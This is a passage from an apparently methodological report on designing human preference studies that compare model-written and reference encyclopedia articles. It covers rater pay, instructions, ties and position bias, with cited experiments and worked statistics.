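| Per mark | $4.80 | 28.0 | 64% | 49% |

Workers paid by the hour spent over 60% longer on each graph than those paid per graph, and they were more accurate. They were also idle 15% of the time, compared with 10%, but this explains only a small part of the extra time.

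This is good evidence that paying per item makes people hurry. It is weaker evidence about how pay affects article comparisons, because looking longer at a graph can reveal a real dip, but rereading an article may not change which one a rater prefers. Accuracy also increased much less than the time people spent.

Hourly pay needs some protection against people who stay idle to be paid for more time. Mao and colleagues ended a session after three minutes without activity. That would be a bad rule for the encyclopedia study, because a single article takes more than six minutes to read and an attentive rater may hardly touch the mouse.

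Nakano and colleagues relied more on knowing their raters. Applicants did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater. They agreed with the raters 74% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. Most raters surveyed said the pay was fair, but the survey left out anyone who had completed fewer than 32 tasks. This supervision is practical with 56 contractors, five of whom did about half the work, but it would be much harder with several hundred strangers who each judge one or two pairs.

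Mao and colleagues discuss a well-known case in favour of piece rates. Safelite, a company that installs car windscreens, became 44% more productive after it switched from hourly pay to pay per windscreen. But Safelite had a policy that discouraged careless work, and a manager can check whether a windscreen was installed properly. When a rater chooses between two articles, nobody can tell from the choice alone whether the rater read both in full.

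### Does higher pay buy more care?

Early experiments suggested that higher pay increases the amount of work people do but not its quality. In 2009, the sociologist Duncan Watts and a colleague at Yahoo Research offered online workers different rates for the same tasks, according to a Penn Gazette report on a talk by Watts. The better-paid workers did more tasks, but they weren't more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate didn't feel generous to them. Mao and colleagues report that Rogstadius and colleagues made a similar observation in 2011.

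Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result with a task closer to reading articles. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread texts of 500 to 700 words, each with 20 planted spelling errors. All the workers saw a fee of $0.50 before starting. Those who then learned that they would get another $1 whatever they did found 1.3 more errors on average than those paid only $0.50.

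The improvement could have come from gratitude for the surprise, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which workers looked for differences between pictures. Workers again did better work for $1.50 than for $0.50, and knowing about the extra dollar in advance made no clear difference.

The likely explanation is fear of rejection. On Mechanical Turk, a client can refuse to pay for work and damage the worker's approval rate. When Ho and colleagues promised the basic fee to anyone who found at least one error, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors. The researchers describe a worker's choice with the equation

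U(q) = p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here q is the quality of the work, p is the basic fee, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of the chance of getting each payment for work of quality q. The worker chooses q to maximize U. If the basic fee is certain, raising p adds the same amount to U for good work and bad work, so it gives the worker no reason to try harder. If bad work might go unpaid, raising p gives the worker more to lose.

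This may also explain why the experiments' results differ. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in the earlier experiments either had easy tasks or had instructions that told them roughly how much work was enough. Their own workers didn't know how much was enough, so those on higher pay had a reason to do extra work to be safe.

By the same reasoning, a small chance of rejection may do little to stop raters who only want the money from skimming long articles. Suppose a rater values their time at $12 an hour, the median of the lowest rates that workers in Huang and colleagues' survey would accept. Skimming saves 11.5 minutes, worth $2.30. If careful work always earns the fee, a rater paid $4.13 a pair still gains by skimming unless the chance of rejection is above 56%. At $7.50 a pair, the threshold is 31%. Both thresholds would be lower for raters who worry about their approval rate or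 whose conscience bothers them.

Very high pay can even backfire. One worker in the survey said that it makes people rush to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them. Huang and colleagues also warn that such pay attracts spammers. These are opinions, not measurements of quality, and the rushing depends on raters competing for the same tasks. If the researchers in the encyclopedia study reserved ten pairs for each of 30 raters, nobody would need to rush.

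None of these experiments varied pay for people comparing long texts, so the effect on a study like this one is uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that extra pay helped on tasks where people who spent longer did better. In proofreading, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found, although careful people may be both slower and better at finding errors. A pilot for the encyclopedia study could include some pairs with a known answer, such as an article and its shuffled copy. If raters who take longer do no better on these pairs, paying for more time probably won't help.

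### What a bonus rewards

A bonus can cost less than a raise. Ho and colleagues offered some proofreaders an extra $1 only if they found 75% of the errors that other workers had found. These proofreaders improved about as much as those who got the extra $1 unconditionally, but cost $0.97 each instead of $1.50.

A five-cent bonus made no visible difference, but larger ones did, with diminishing returns. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) found that the amount alone affected neither quality nor effort, perhaps because even the smallest bonus was four times the basic fee and every group was offered one. People in that study did work harder when the bonus rose from one task to the next and less hard when it fell, so a study that cuts its rates halfway through could make its later judgements worse.

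The wording of the target matters too. Ho and colleagues offered one group the bonus for finding five errors and another group the bonus for finding 25% of the errors other workers had found. With 20 errors in each text, the two targets were nearly the same, yet the second group found 1.9 more errors. The second group didn't know how many errors there were and may have thought it needed more than five.

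An article comparison has no errors to count, so researchers would have to tie the bonus to something else, such as agreement with other raters. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting their fellow workers' answers. This scheme makes sense when a question has a right answer, because a worker's best guess about the others' answers is often the right one. In an article comparison, it would reward raters for choosing the article they think most people prefer. A rater who liked the plainer article but expected others to like the one with more subheadings would have a reason to choose the second. Agreement and kappa would rise, but the study would lose raters' own judgements of which article is better.

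Tying pay to other targets has similar problems. In the planet experiment, workers paid for each mark made about 1.9 marks per graph, compared with about 1.4 in the other two groups, and were the least accurate. A bonus for long rationales would likely make raters write more. The safest option is to pay for correct answers on a small set of pairs with known answers, mixed in with the real ones, though this still tests only whether a rater can spot the planted fault.

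Raters also have to believe they will be paid. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 73% of workers said bonuses make them try harder, and 49% said higher pay does. Some added that a bonus means little from a client they don't trust, because the client can delay it or never pay it.

### Fair pay as an obligation

Researchers should pay raters fairly even if it doesn't change the data. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which the median wage on Mechanical Turk was around $2 an hour and only 4% of workers earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The minimum wage doesn't protect these workers because the law treats them as independent contractors.

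The fee also has to cover time that no client pays for. Díaz and colleagues cite a report of 18 minutes of unpaid work, such as searching for tasks, for every paid hour. At that ratio, a rater with a nominal rate of $16 an hour earns about $12.30, and the $1 fee for two encyclopedia articles comes to about $3 an hour.

Fear of losing the fee seems to have made the proofreaders more careful, so a promise to pay everyone could slightly reduce quality. Better data is therefore an unreliable argument for fair pay, even though it appeals to people who control budgets. The promise may still be right. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowd workers had experienced rejected or unpaid work, and they note that unclear instructions often cause the rejections. When the question is which article someone prefers, a client has an especially weak case for refusing to pay because the answer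 looks odd.

In the encyclopedia study, the researchers could pay everyone who completes the comparisons, exclude the judgements of raters who fail a check announced in advance, and not hire those raters again. They would lose some money to careless raters, but an honest rater with unusual taste would still get paid.

### What more money cannot fix

Pay can encourage people to use their skills, but it can't give them expertise. Ho and colleagues asked 400 workers to transcribe short recordings of people with heavy accents. Workers without a bonus got about 75% of the words right, and none of three bonus schemes produced a significant improvement. Their hearing seems to have limited their accuracy. Similarly, a general reader paid $30 an hour may read an article about the Suez Canal twice and still not notice that its structure buries the main event.

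Payment rules can keep experts out of a study, whatever its budget. All the expert writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study lived in the United States, because the university's payment system couldn't pay people abroad who had no American tax number.

Paying raters does not remove a bias they share, such as a liking for tidy headings. It could even hide the bias, since attentive raters who share it would agree with each other more often than bored ones.

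Paying raters doesn't ensure that they read the texts. Huang and colleagues paid a rate that many workers consider fair, and they still had to discard 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete. They had deliberately set a low approval requirement, which probably let in more careless workers than usual. Paying for time doesn't ensure reading either, because workers in the survey said that when a task imposes a minimum time, they often do something else until it has passed. A rater could also give both articles to a chatbot, copy its answer and collect the full fee.

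## How should raters be told to read and choose?

Even with fair pay and enough time, raters need to know what "better" means and how to read the articles. Researchers can explain both in a long manual, or ask one question and leave the rest to the rater. One team tried something close to each approach in the same project.

### Seven steps or one page

In 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, in *WebGPT*, gave their raters a video and a detailed document on how to compare two answers to a question. The model is long out of date, but the procedure is still a good example of detailed instructions. It had seven steps:

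1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or nobody should answer it.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how far those references can be trusted.
4. Mark every claim in the answer for relevance and for how well the references support it.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant material, on the usefulness of the rest, and on coherence.
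7. Weigh all this up and say which answer is more useful overall.

The instructions also gave a rough order of priority for the last step, with unsupported claims first, whether the answer dealt with the core question second, and coherence fourth. That order suits a test of factual answers but would be wrong for a study of which article is better written.

In these ten-minute comparisons, raters agreed 73% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Raters who chose at random would agree slightly more than half the time on this measure, so 73% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. We can't attribute all of this agreement to the seven steps, because for most of the project raters had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons and could go straight to the final rating in the rest.

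For a separate comparison with answers from Reddit, Nakano and colleagues hired new raters and gave them a single page of instructions. They asked the raters which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow, and which would be more helpful to the person who had asked the question. The raters had no claims to mark and no order of priority to follow. The researchers wanted choices like those of real users (ecological validity), but they considered these results less meaningful than the ones from the detailed procedure, partly because minimal instructions make it harder to know which criteria raters are using.

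### What detail changes

Detailed instructions make raters more consistent by deciding some of the question for them. Suppose that in the encyclopedia study the model's article is clearer in 70 of the 100 pairs but more complete in only 20. Left to themselves, 60% of raters go by clarity and 40% by completeness. The model's win rate is then

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%

The win rate becomes 70% if the instructions tell everyone to put clarity first, and 20% if they tell everyone to put completeness first. Raters agree perfectly in both cases, but only because the researchers have chosen what matters. The 50% depends on the mix of raters who happened to take part, so it isn't the true answer either.

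Telling raters exactly what to judge makes the results easier to interpret, but giving them few instructions keeps the task closer to how people normally read. For the encyclopedia study, it seems enough to tell raters that "better written" means clearer and better arranged, without saying which matters more.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested how much it helps to have raters mark errors in detail. Professional translators compared pairs of machine translations either by marking every error with a category and a severity, or by just saying which translation was better on a five-point scale. The same three translators judged each passage both ways.

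| | Marking every error | Choosing only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 12% | 16% |

Marking errors raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) substantially for German but hardly at all for Chinese. Marking errors also took about three times as long, so researchers could collect three simple judgements in the time needed for one detailed one. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three simple judgements with an agreement of 0.24 has a reliability of about 0.49, which is higher than the 0.36 from one detailed judgement.

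The two methods also produced the same winner in nine of ten pairs of translation systems, and in the tenth the simple choices showed no clear winner. So if researchers only want to know which system is better, simple choices from more people look like the better use of money. But the passages averaged only 32 words in one language pair and 72 in the other, and agreement was highest on the shortest ones. Raters who must keep 3,000 words in mind may need more help.

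### Reading before choosing

Instructions can also tell raters how to read. The 16 raters in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* compared long research reports by AI systems, and they had to follow a fixed series of steps before choosing. They first noted what the query asked for, including any sub-questions and the intended audience. They then read the first report and the second in full, without comparing them. Finally, they reread the two side by side, looking at relevance to the query, usefulness, completeness and coherence.

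The researchers wanted to stop raters from choosing a winner after skimming the first few paragraphs. This is sensible because an opening shows little about how an article is organised. For example, an article on the Suez Canal may begin with a clear summary but later describe the nationalisation twice.

Noting the needs before reading gives raters a standard that doesn't come from whichever text they read first. This fits the encyclopedia study less well, because a rater who lists what an article on the Suez Canal should cover will probably judge coverage rather than the writing, which is what the study asks about.

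The researchers recommended 10 to 15 minutes a pair and flagged any pair that took less than three. For two encyclopedia articles, a three-minute minimum would catch only people going faster than 1,000 words a minute. Someone who read the first article properly and glanced at the second would take more than six minutes and not be flagged. A better way to enforce the order is to show each article alone on the screen, then both together with the question. This can't make anyone read, but it would stop raters from choosing before they had opened the second article.

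### Telling raters what to ignore

Some instructions tell raters what should not affect their choice. *PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 AI researchers to compare scientific papers written by its own AI system with papers written by people and by other systems. Some papers carried a conference template, a watermark or the authors' names, which could make them look more prestigious. The guidelines told raters to disregard these, not to decide on length alone, and to evaluate each paper independently before comparing them. The raters of the research reports received similar warnings about length, formatting and the number of citations.

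A warning only helps if raters recognise the bias in themselves. People who pick the article with more subheadings probably think they are rewarding good organisation, so they have no reason to apply the warning to their own choice. Others may overcorrect and penalise the longer text for useful detail. The guidelines for the research reports handle this fairly well by having raters count padding against a report and give weight to headings only if they make it more coherent or better suited to the query.

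Direct evidence that such warnings work is hard to find. Both studies gave the guidelines to every rater, so the results can't show what people would have chosen without them. The encyclopedia study could test this by warning a random half of its raters about subheadings and checking whether they chose the article with more subheadings less often than the other half did. But with 150 comparisons in each half, a difference of up to about 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

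Removing a distraction is safer than asking raters to ignore it. Deleting a conference header takes a minute, while researchers have no way to check whether raters ignored it.

### Fifty-one lawyers

Raters can also score each text against a rubric, a detailed list of criteria worth points, instead of comparing the two directly. The text with the higher score wins. Yang and colleagues tested this method against pairwise choices with 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks came from a collection by Harvey, a legal AI company, and resembled work at large law firms. One was to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favour.

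For each task, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality, called excellent, good and intermediate, so they knew which text was supposed to win. The prompts differed only in the level requested for six qualities, such as precision and depth of analysis. There were 50 versions at each level, and each lawyer saw one from each level.

The lawyers alternated between the two methods. On one task a lawyer scored the three answers with a rubric that legal experts had written for it. On the next, the lawyer compared the three answers in pairs, with no ties allowed. Nobody used both methods on the same task. The results were:

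| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgements | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A tied rubric score counts as half a match, so the rubrics' 54.2% is barely better than guessing. The 66.9% for choices is enough when many people judge. Each task and pair of levels had about 17 choices, and if each choice independently has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The lawyers' pooled choices put two levels in the intended order in 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the levels, compared with 53% to 60% for their pooled rubric scores.

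But the intended order may not be the true order of quality. The answer meant to be better was almost always longer, and a follow-up test suggests that length explains a good part of the lawyers' preference for it. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years of experience matched the intended order in only 56% of comparisons, compared with about 74% for those with less than eight years. Perhaps the more experienced lawyers were less impressed by the thoroughness the prompts asked for, but seven people are too few to be sure.

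The rubrics may also have been too coarse. Two answers from different levels received the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time. A rubric with finer distinctions might have done better, so the experiment is stronger evidence for pairwise choices than against rubrics in general.

### An easier judgement or a quicker skim?

A rough estimate of reading speed suggests that many lawyers skimmed when they compared legal documents. Judging by the differences in length that Yang and colleagues report, the three answers to a typical task came to roughly 4,500 words. Three comparisons, at a median of about two minutes each, take just under six minutes, so even a lawyer who read each answer only once would have had to read about 780 words a minute. Three rubric scores take about 14 minutes, which allows a more believable 320 words a minute.

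The slower half of the evaluations also matched the intended order more often (70.8%) than the faster half (64.9%). Careful lawyers may simply be both slower and more accurate, but the difference is consistent with skimming doing some harm.

Even the faster comparisons did much better than the rubrics, so skimming can't explain everything. It is probably easier to say which of two texts is better than to award points for a dozen criteria. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have saved part of the time through habits such as favouring the longer text, which usually gave the intended answer in their experiment. That habit would be useless in the encyclopedia study, where every article has 1,500 words. A rater who finished a pair there in two minutes would have to choose on some other quick impression, so researchers shouldn't treat the lawyers' results as a reason to let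 raters hurry.

### One question or several

Asking for a single overall choice is quick and close to what readers do anyway, but it can hide a serious fault. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that, among responses to clinical cases, those with higher Bradley–Terry scores, which measure overall preference, tended to do worse on qualities critical for safety.

Judging separate qualities first can change the overall verdict. In *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected people's choices between news articles, some by journalists and some by language models, and asked GPT-4 to judge the same 283 pairs. GPT-4 matched the human choices 53% of the time when it gave only an overall verdict, and 72% when it first compared the articles on six qualities, such as readability and objectivity. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 59%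 and 69%.

This is good evidence about how to question a model. It is weaker evidence about people, who may consider readability without any prompting.

Separate questions also have a problem, the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every rating. A rater who enjoys the opening of the Suez Canal article may call it better organised and more detailed without checking either. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research on this effect in scoring writing with rubrics. Because of it, a study can seem to have measured several qualities when it has mostly measured raters' overall impressions.

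Suppose raters in the encyclopedia study say which article has clearer sentences, which is better organised and which is more detailed, and the model wins 70% of the time on each question. If the three answers were independent, one article would win on all three in

0.7³ + 0.3³ ≈ 37%

of comparisons. If the actual figure is 85%, there may be a halo effect. But some of the overlap could be real, because people who write clear sentences often organise them well too. The numbers alone can't separate these explanations.

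Comparing an article with a shuffled copy can show whether raters judge sentences separately from organisation. Both versions contain the same sentences, so if raters consistently answer that the original has clearer ones, their view of the organisation has affected their view of the sentences. Giving each question to a different group prevents raters from carrying an answer over from one question to the next, but they still form an overall impression, and the study needs several times as many comparisons.

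The AI researchers in *PaperOrchestra* answered 12 detailed questions before making their final choice. Answering the questions first makes raters less likely to overlook something, but it also encourages them to give weight to whatever is on the list. If the encyclopedia study is meant to measure what ordinary readers prefer, raters should make their overall choice first, and their answers to any later questions should be treated as clues to their reasons.

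### Ties and degrees of preference

Yang and colleagues told their lawyers to choose even when they had no clear preference, so that every judgement would carry some information. The researchers who compared research reports also banned ties. In their pilot studies, ties were mostly on borderline pairs, which became the noisiest part of the data. They preferred to have at least three people choose and to use the majority choice.

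If undecided raters chose at random, banning ties wouldn't change the expected win rate. In the earlier example with 30 ties in 300 comparisons, splitting the ties evenly leaves the win rate at 70%. If undecided raters have a slight but real preference, a forced choice records it. But they might all rely on the same irrelevant cue, such as a tidier layout, and the win rate could then be anywhere from 65% to 75%, depending on which article the cue favours.

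Allowing ties avoids this, but it gives a tired rater an answer that requires no reading. A reasonable compromise is to force a choice and then ask raters how confident they are. The raters of research reports could mark their confidence as low, medium or high, and the researchers used the low-confidence answers to decide which pairs to check again.

With only two options, a narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one. Suppose the model's article is slightly better in 60 pairs and much worse in 40. Its win rate is 60%. On a five-point scale from −2 to +2, its average score is

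(60 × 1 − 40 × 2) / 100 = −0.2

which puts the reference articles ahead. Neither number is wrong. Someone choosing a model to write thousands of articles without an editor should probably worry about the 40 bad ones, while an editor who can discard them may care more about the 60.

The average has some of the same problems as marks out of ten, since one person's "much better" may be another's "better". Nakano and colleagues collected five-point ratings but merged "much better" with "better" when they trained their model. For the encyclopedia study, raters could choose an article and then say whether it was slightly or clearly better. The researchers would calculate the win rate from the choices alone and report the numbers of slight and clear wins separately.

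## What does randomising the order fix?

A rater in the encyclopedia study has to read one article before the other. The first takes about six minutes, and by the end of it the rater knows more about the subject, is a little more tired and has a standard for judging the second. Researchers can't prevent these effects, but they can randomise which article comes first so that neither side gets all of the advantage.

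### Why position might matter

Raters probably remember the second article better because they have just finished it. They also know something about the subject by the time they start it. If the first article has explained who Ferdinand de Lesseps was and why he wanted a canal at Suez, the second will be easier to follow, but it may also be duller because it tells the same story again.

Fatigue could also help or hurt the second article, because a tired rater may miss a muddled paragraph or a good explanation. Raters judge the second article by the standard the first one set. If the first opens with a summary, they notice at once when the second doesn't, but if only the second has a summary, they may not think to mark the first down for lacking one.

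Some position bias comes from the rating website rather than from how people read. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, found 13 people who chose the left-hand image every time in a set of image-quality comparisons. The website had preselected the left button, so these raters could give that answer just by clicking through.

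These causes favour different positions, so it is hard to guess which position will have the advantage, let alone subtract the right amount from the result.

### How strong is the bias in people?

The clearest figure comes from *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 experienced raters chose which of two story summaries, each four to eight sentences long, was more like a third. They picked the first one about 58% of the time. Some of the excess over 50% could be luck, because every rater saw a given pair in the same order and the first summary could have been the better answer more often. But with 1,237 sets of stories, luck would rarely explain more than three of the eight percentage points. The researchers had also kept only sets on which two language models disagreed, and position probably matters more when the choice is hard.

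Other raters have shown the opposite bias. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) had Mechanical Turk workers choose the most correct answer to questions about English, with the answers in random order. With two answers, workers chose the last one more often, but with eight they favoured those near the top, perhaps because they put less effort into each answer when there were more to read.

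In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters also leaned towards the second text, preferring the second of two chatbot replies in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was position bias, because stronger models might have written more of the second replies. Randomising the order would have made a difference in model strength a much less likely explanation.

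Sometimes order causes no visible bias. In *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022), students comparing projects they had given the same grade didn't noticeably favour the ones they had seen earlier or later.

So the bias in people looks modest, and its direction varies from task to task. But none of these studies used texts anywhere near 1,500 words, and memory and fatigue could well have larger effects in the encyclopedia study.

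Position bias in model judges is much better documented. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues) tested 15 of them in more than 150,000 evaluations. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) showed model judges each pair in both orders. They chose whichever text came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Small changes to the task can shift the bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the first summary 37% of the time in one run and 60% in another that differed only in whether ties were allowed.

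A judge that favours the first reply can score highly if the order is fixed. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that scored 94.9% on a test in which the better reply always came first. When the researchers tried both orders, the evaluator chose whichever reply came first in 75.8% of pairs.

These results are a good reason to randomise the order for model judges, but they are poor evidence of how large the bias is in people, who get tired and remember what they have read.

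### What averaging does to a win rate

The Bradley–Terry model from the first section needs only one more term to include position. Let d be the difference in quality between the model's article and the reference article, and let b be the advantage of the favoured position. The model's article then wins with probability

s(d + b) in the favoured position

s(d − b) in the other position

where s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. If each article has the favoured position half the time, the expected win rate is the average of the two:

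win rate = [s(d + b) + s(d − b)] / 2

When the articles are equally good, d is 0. Since s(b) and s(−b) always add up to 1, the average is exactly 50%, however strong the bias. If the model's article is better by any amount, the average is above 50%, so under these assumptions the bias can't make the better article lose when the order is balanced.

It can make the better text's lead look smaller, though. With d = 0.85, which is a true win rate of about 70%, the results are:

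| Position effect b | Model's article in favoured position | In the other position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| 0.4 | 77.7% | 61.1% | 69.4% |
| 1 | 86.4% | 46.3% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 94.5% | 24.0% | 59.3% |

The 58% in Hatzel and colleagues' study implies a b of about 0.3 if all the choices were toss-ups, and a little more if they weren't. With a b of that size, balancing the order solves nearly the whole problem. Without balancing, the reported win rate could be 61% or 78%, depending on which article the researchers put first.

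When b is 2, balancing the order still identifies the right winner, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 9.

Careless raters have a similar effect. Suppose 30% of raters always pick the left-hand article and the other 70% judge properly. With the model's article on the left half the time, a true win rate of 70% appears as

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%

If the model's article were always on the left, it would win 79% of the time, and if it were always on the right, 49%. Randomising the order turns the careless choices from a bias into noise, but the measured win rate is still six points too low. To close that gap, the researchers need fewer careless raters.

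Even a few poor votes can matter when competitors are close. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that a model can move by up to five places on a public ranking if 10% of votes are poor.

Shrinkage can also create a difference where none exists. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 70B chose between product descriptions written by people and by language models. Position decided 72% of its choices when Llama had written the machine description, but only 26% when another model had. This made Llama's preference for machine text look about 20 points weaker when the text was its own. The difference almost vanished when the analysis included only pairs where Llama chose the same description in both orders.

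### Coin flips and exact balance

The simplest way to randomise is to flip a coin for each pair. This puts the model's article first half the time on average, but a single study can still get an uneven split. In 100 flips, a split of 60 to 40 or more uneven happens about 6% of the time. If the model's article had the favoured position in 60 of the 100 pairs, the model's win rate would rise from 69.4% to 71.1% with a b of 0.4, and from 59.3% to 66.3% with a b of 2.

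Small studies are more likely to end up with an uneven order by chance. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) had one rater compare each of 30 pairs of stories in randomised order. If a coin flip decides the order of each pair, the 30 pairs will split 18 to 12 or more unevenly about 36% of the time.

Flipping separately for every rater would give the encyclopedia study 300 flips, and a 60–40 split would then occur less than once in a thousand studies. It would also keep position bias from being mistaken for agreement. Suppose two raters, both with a b of 2, compare two equally good articles. They agree 79% of the time if they see the articles in the same order, but only 21% of the time if they see them in opposite orders.

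Exact counterbalancing prevents a chance imbalance in which article comes first. The researchers decide in advance that the model's article will come first in 150 of the 300 comparisons, and use chance only to choose which ones. With three raters per pair, they can't split any pair evenly, but they can put the model's article first for two raters in 50 pairs and for one rater in the other 50. If each of 30 raters judges ten pairs, each rater can also see the model's article first exactly five times.

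Balancing the order takes only a little planning, so there is no good reason to rely on coin flips. The researchers should avoid a regular pattern such as left, right, left, right, because a rater who recognises the model's article once could predict where it will appear next. They also need to recheck the balance after excluding any raters.

If the study shows each article alone before putting them side by side, the article that a rater reads first can appear on either the left or the right. Researchers should balance both reading order and screen side, which gives four arrangements for each pair.

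### Showing the same rater both orders

Another option is to have each rater judge every pair twice, once in each order. This works well for model judges, which keep no memory of the first comparison. *FiRE* (2026) doesn't use this test with people because they may remember the texts or their earlier answer. Someone who recognises the two Suez articles will probably repeat their first choice, which would hide any order bias.

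In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had each of 75 Mechanical Turk workers judge 15 pairs of short answers in both orders. Workers chose the position that did better both times in 20% of pairs.

That sounds like a sizeable bias, but a person who flipped a coin every time would choose the first answer twice in 25% of pairs and the last answer twice in another 25%. The sign of bias is a gap between the two figures. For a pair with d = 0.85, and assuming that the rater's two choices are independent, the expected results are:

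| Result of the two judgements | No position effect | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's article both times | 49% | 47% |
| Reference article both times | 9% | 9% |
| Favoured position both times | 21% | 30% |
| Other position both times | 21% | 14% |

Even a rater with no position bias contradicts themselves in 42% of these pairs, because the articles are so close that the rater's choice varies. Koo and colleagues' 20% figure is therefore weak evidence of position bias on its own.

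The table also shows that throwing away the inconsistent pairs inflates the model's win rate. Among the consistent pairs, the model's article wins about 84% of the time, compared with the true 70%. Counting an inconsistent pair as half a win for each article avoids this.

For the encyclopedia study, showing different raters different orders is the better choice. It gives the same balance without the memory problem, and the money for a second reading can pay for another rater instead.

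### The sequence of pairs

Ten comparisons at 15.5 minutes each take more than two and a half hours, so raters are more tired when they judge the last pairs of a session than the first. Burghardt and colleagues asked much shorter questions, but still gave each worker only ten because they expected the quality of the choices to fall after that.

Suppose every rater judges history articles first and science articles second. The model's true win rate is 70% on both. By the second half, raters are tired enough to pick a side without reading in 40% of comparisons, so the win rate on science falls to

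0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%

The researchers might conclude that the model writes better about history than about science. If they shuffle the pairs separately for each rater, both subjects come out at about 66%.

The overall win rate is 66% whether or not the order is randomised. Randomising makes comparisons between subjects fair, but it doesn't reduce fatigue. Splitting the work into sessions of two or three pairs would reduce it, and Hatzel and colleagues capped the number of tasks a rater could do in a day.

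### Testing for position bias

The test is easy if the researchers record where each article appeared. Suppose the encyclopedia study produces these results:

| Position of the model's article | Comparisons | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 150 | 117 | 78% |
| Right | 150 | 92 | 61% |

Without position bias, the two win rates should be about the same. They differ by almost 17 points, and if the judgements are independent, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

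The same numbers give estimates of d and b. Convert each win rate p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives 1.27 on the left and 0.46 on the right. Then

d = (1.27 + 0.46) / 2 ≈ 0.86

b = (1.27 − 0.46) / 2 ≈ 0.40

The corrected win rate is s(0.86), or about 70%, compared with a plain average of 69.7%. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chatbot ranking whose Bradley–Terry model includes a fixed term of this kind, which can account for a general preference for one side.

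The correction assumes that every rater has the same bias. In the earlier example, where 30% of raters always pick the left, the win rates are 79% and 49%. Their average is 64%, and the formula corrects this to 65.5%, but the true rate is 70%. The correction recovers only a quarter of the loss because it treats a minority of raters who don't read as a mild bias in everyone.

A simpler test is to count how often each position wins, as *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) does for model judges. In the table above, raters chose the left-hand article 117 + 58 = 175 times out of 300, or 58%. This test works only if the model's article is on the left in half of the comparisons. If it were on the left in 200 of the 300 and won 70% of the time whichever side it was on, the left-hand article would win 57% of the time without any position bias.

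With 300 comparisons, a gap of less than about ten points could easily be chance. A balanced study of that size can therefore miss a small bias, but most biases it misses would barely affect its result. A gap of ten points corresponds to a b of about 0.25, which lowers a balanced win rate of 70% by only about a quarter of a point.

Comparing an article's win rates on the left and on the right won't reveal position bias if the raters' biases cancel out. If half the raters strongly favour the left and half strongly favour the right, the two win rates will match, but the overall result will still shrink towards 50%. Researchers have to look at each rater separately to find this.

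Xu and colleagues developed a method that estimates how much each rater favours one side, while allowing for which items raters generally choose. It flagged six of the 346 people who compared texts by reading difficulty and 17 of the 94 who compared the ages of faces in photographs.

Two raters each chose the left text in all six of their comparisons. One rater's choices matched the overall ranking five times and the other's only three times, so the method flagged only the second. Counting left choices alone would have treated them the same. Checking choices against the ranking is sensible, though it could be unfair to a rater with unusual taste whose favourites happened to be on the left.

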